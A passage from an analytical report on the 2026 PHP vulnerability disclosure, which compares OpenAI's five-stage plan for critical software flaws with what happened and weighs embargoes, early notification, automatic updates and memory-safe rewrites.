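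This argument is good but not conclusive. The neglected sites show roughly what happens without an emergency response, but a filter or hosting company may have protected some of them without their owners doing anything. Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins, gives more credit to the secrecy before the release but largely agrees with Hunt about how difficult the attacks were. "We got lucky," Whittaker wrote, adding that we might not be next time.

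Foster reports that others called the shutdowns overkill because no real working exploit existed. That argument was stronger on 21 October than a week later, after the attacks on the firewalls. The wilder claims were never well supported. For example, Bored Panda ran a headline about AI agents hacking "half the internet", but its article cites a tracker that listed 50 prominent sites or services offline, most of them closed as a precaution.

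### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI published a plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software along with its announcement about PHP. It said it had already found several other significant flaws and expected many more in the coming months. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages, which can be set beside what happened with PHP:

| Stage | What people would do | What happened with PHP |
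|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it | The fix took ten weeks and missed a case |
| 2. Early notice | Organisations that need time prepare packages, filters and other protections | Distributors and security companies prepared in advance |
| 3. Governments | Responders bring in the relevant agencies | OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, two White House bodies and agencies abroad |
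| 4. Wider notice | Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | Close to 100 vendors knew, and the news leaked |
| 5. After the release | Responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix | About a quarter of exposed services had the fix after six days |

Much of this was already normal practice. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to develop fixes in private and keep a list of organisations to notify early. OpenAI's main additions are AI testing of the fix, a separate stage for governments and clearer rules about who is told what.

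Maintainers would make the final decision on who is told early. They would consider how an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Debian would qualify easily, because many servers depend on its packages. The bakery's host probably wouldn't, since it can install Debian's package on release day. Each organisation would receive only the information its job required. A firewall company might need a working exploit to test its filter, while others might only need to know which signs of an attack to look for in their logs.

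It makes sense to leave this decision to maintainers, because they know who distributes their software and have less to gain than a security company from favouring particular customers. But PHP's team had no direct contacts at some of the large hosts and needed OpenAI and Wiz to approach them. A small project might have the final say and still accept whatever list a large company gave it.

The plan also covers the timing of disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that it finds in other people's software, sets no fixed deadline by default, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI’s New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities*. This suits a difficult repair like PHP's, but it puts little pressure on a project that has stopped making progress. Under the new plan, the people involved would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers used the flaw, if it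 leaked, if a public patch revealed it or if a stalled repair put users at greater risk.

### Would the plan have prevented the leak?

Probably not. OpenAI based the plan on its work with PHP, so much of it was already in place when the news got out.

The leak happened while many organisations were preparing for the release, which corresponds to the second and fourth stages. Giving maintainers the final say would not have controlled what insiders told others. The forum user heard from a contact who said there was no embargo. Chainguard says one of the original researchers gave it a hint before it received the full details. Calif published its video by mistake, and PHP's maintainers could hardly have kept the flaw secret from the company that found it.

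Giving each organisation less information might have helped a little. The forum post contained no technical description, but it included the two CVE numbers and the planned date, which many insiders needed in order to prepare. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

The plan would not have settled the dispute over Chainguard's early release either. The two sides disagreed about whether attackers were already using the flaws, so both could have cited OpenAI's conditions for reconsidering the date. An agreement made in advance would have to specify what counts as exploitation and who decides.

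The plan might have helped more with the repair, because an AI model told to attack the October fix might have found the case that the fix missed. It isn't clear how much such testing PHP's developers did before the release.

OpenAI's condition about stalled repairs also describes PHP's trouble in 2024. But the plan is for critical flaws, and nobody had shown then that the memory problem was critical. Maintainers would also need a rule for suspected flaws, such as a date by which they must choose an imperfect fix or ask outsiders to try to build an exploit.

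### Other ways to gain time

#### Shorter embargoes

A shorter embargo gives other people less time to find a flaw. It would have helped PHP little, because the developers spent most of the ten weeks writing the fix. They finished the final version on 18 October, a day after Amazon recorded the first attempt and three days before PHP released the fix. To release it more than a few days earlier, they would have had to publish a less complete version.

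Adding developers would have been a better way to shorten the embargo, but only if they knew PHP's engine well. A deadline of a week or two seems reasonable for a flaw that takes an afternoon to fix.

#### Fewer insiders

If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking, cutting the number told in advance from 100 to 20 raises the chance of keeping the secret from about 37 to 82 percent. But each organisation left out starts work only when attackers can already read the fix. PHP could perhaps have waited to tell some companies until they needed only a day or two to prepare.

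PHP's maintainers changed their approach in November and publicly announced the release time a day ahead. The release was part of PHP's regular four-week cycle, according to The Hacker News. Because the date was public, it could not be leaked, and small hosts learned of it at the same time as large ones. But a notice also prompts attackers to start searching for flaws. Chainguard says it found one of the October flaws in a single night after a vague hint, so even a day's notice carries some risk.

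#### Automatic updates

Automatic updates would do most to protect the many servers whose operators are slow or absent. If PHP on the bakery's server had updated itself on the evening of 21 October, the bakery would have been safe before the attackers broke into their first firewall.

A faulty automatic update could also break thousands of websites overnight. Suppliers can reduce this risk by updating a small share of servers first and stopping if something goes wrong. They also have to protect the update system. In the AOMEI case, attackers used the company's update servers to deliver malicious software to its customers.

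OpenAI has suggested going further, with constant scans of the whole internet that would alert a site's owner or patch the system directly. It also asks whether operators should be able to use a vulnerability to repair a machine that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. That seems acceptable if the bakery's host has lost the password to its own server. It would be much harder to justify a stranger doing it, since they would be breaking in and might damage a system they didn't understand.

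#### Memory-safe rewrites

PHP's engine is written in C, where programmers have to make sure they don't use memory after releasing it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. If PHP's developers rewrote the engine in such a language, they could remove most flaws like the PHP2Shell pair, including ones nobody has found.

AI agents could probably translate much of the code quickly. It would be harder to make the new engine behave like the old one for millions of websites and work with third-party extensions written in C. Those extensions could still corrupt memory. Developers could start with the code that unpacks requests, which strangers can reach most easily.

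A rewrite also wouldn't remove mistakes in logic. A PHP engine written in Rust could still leave behind the half-written session files that made phpAfterShell possible.
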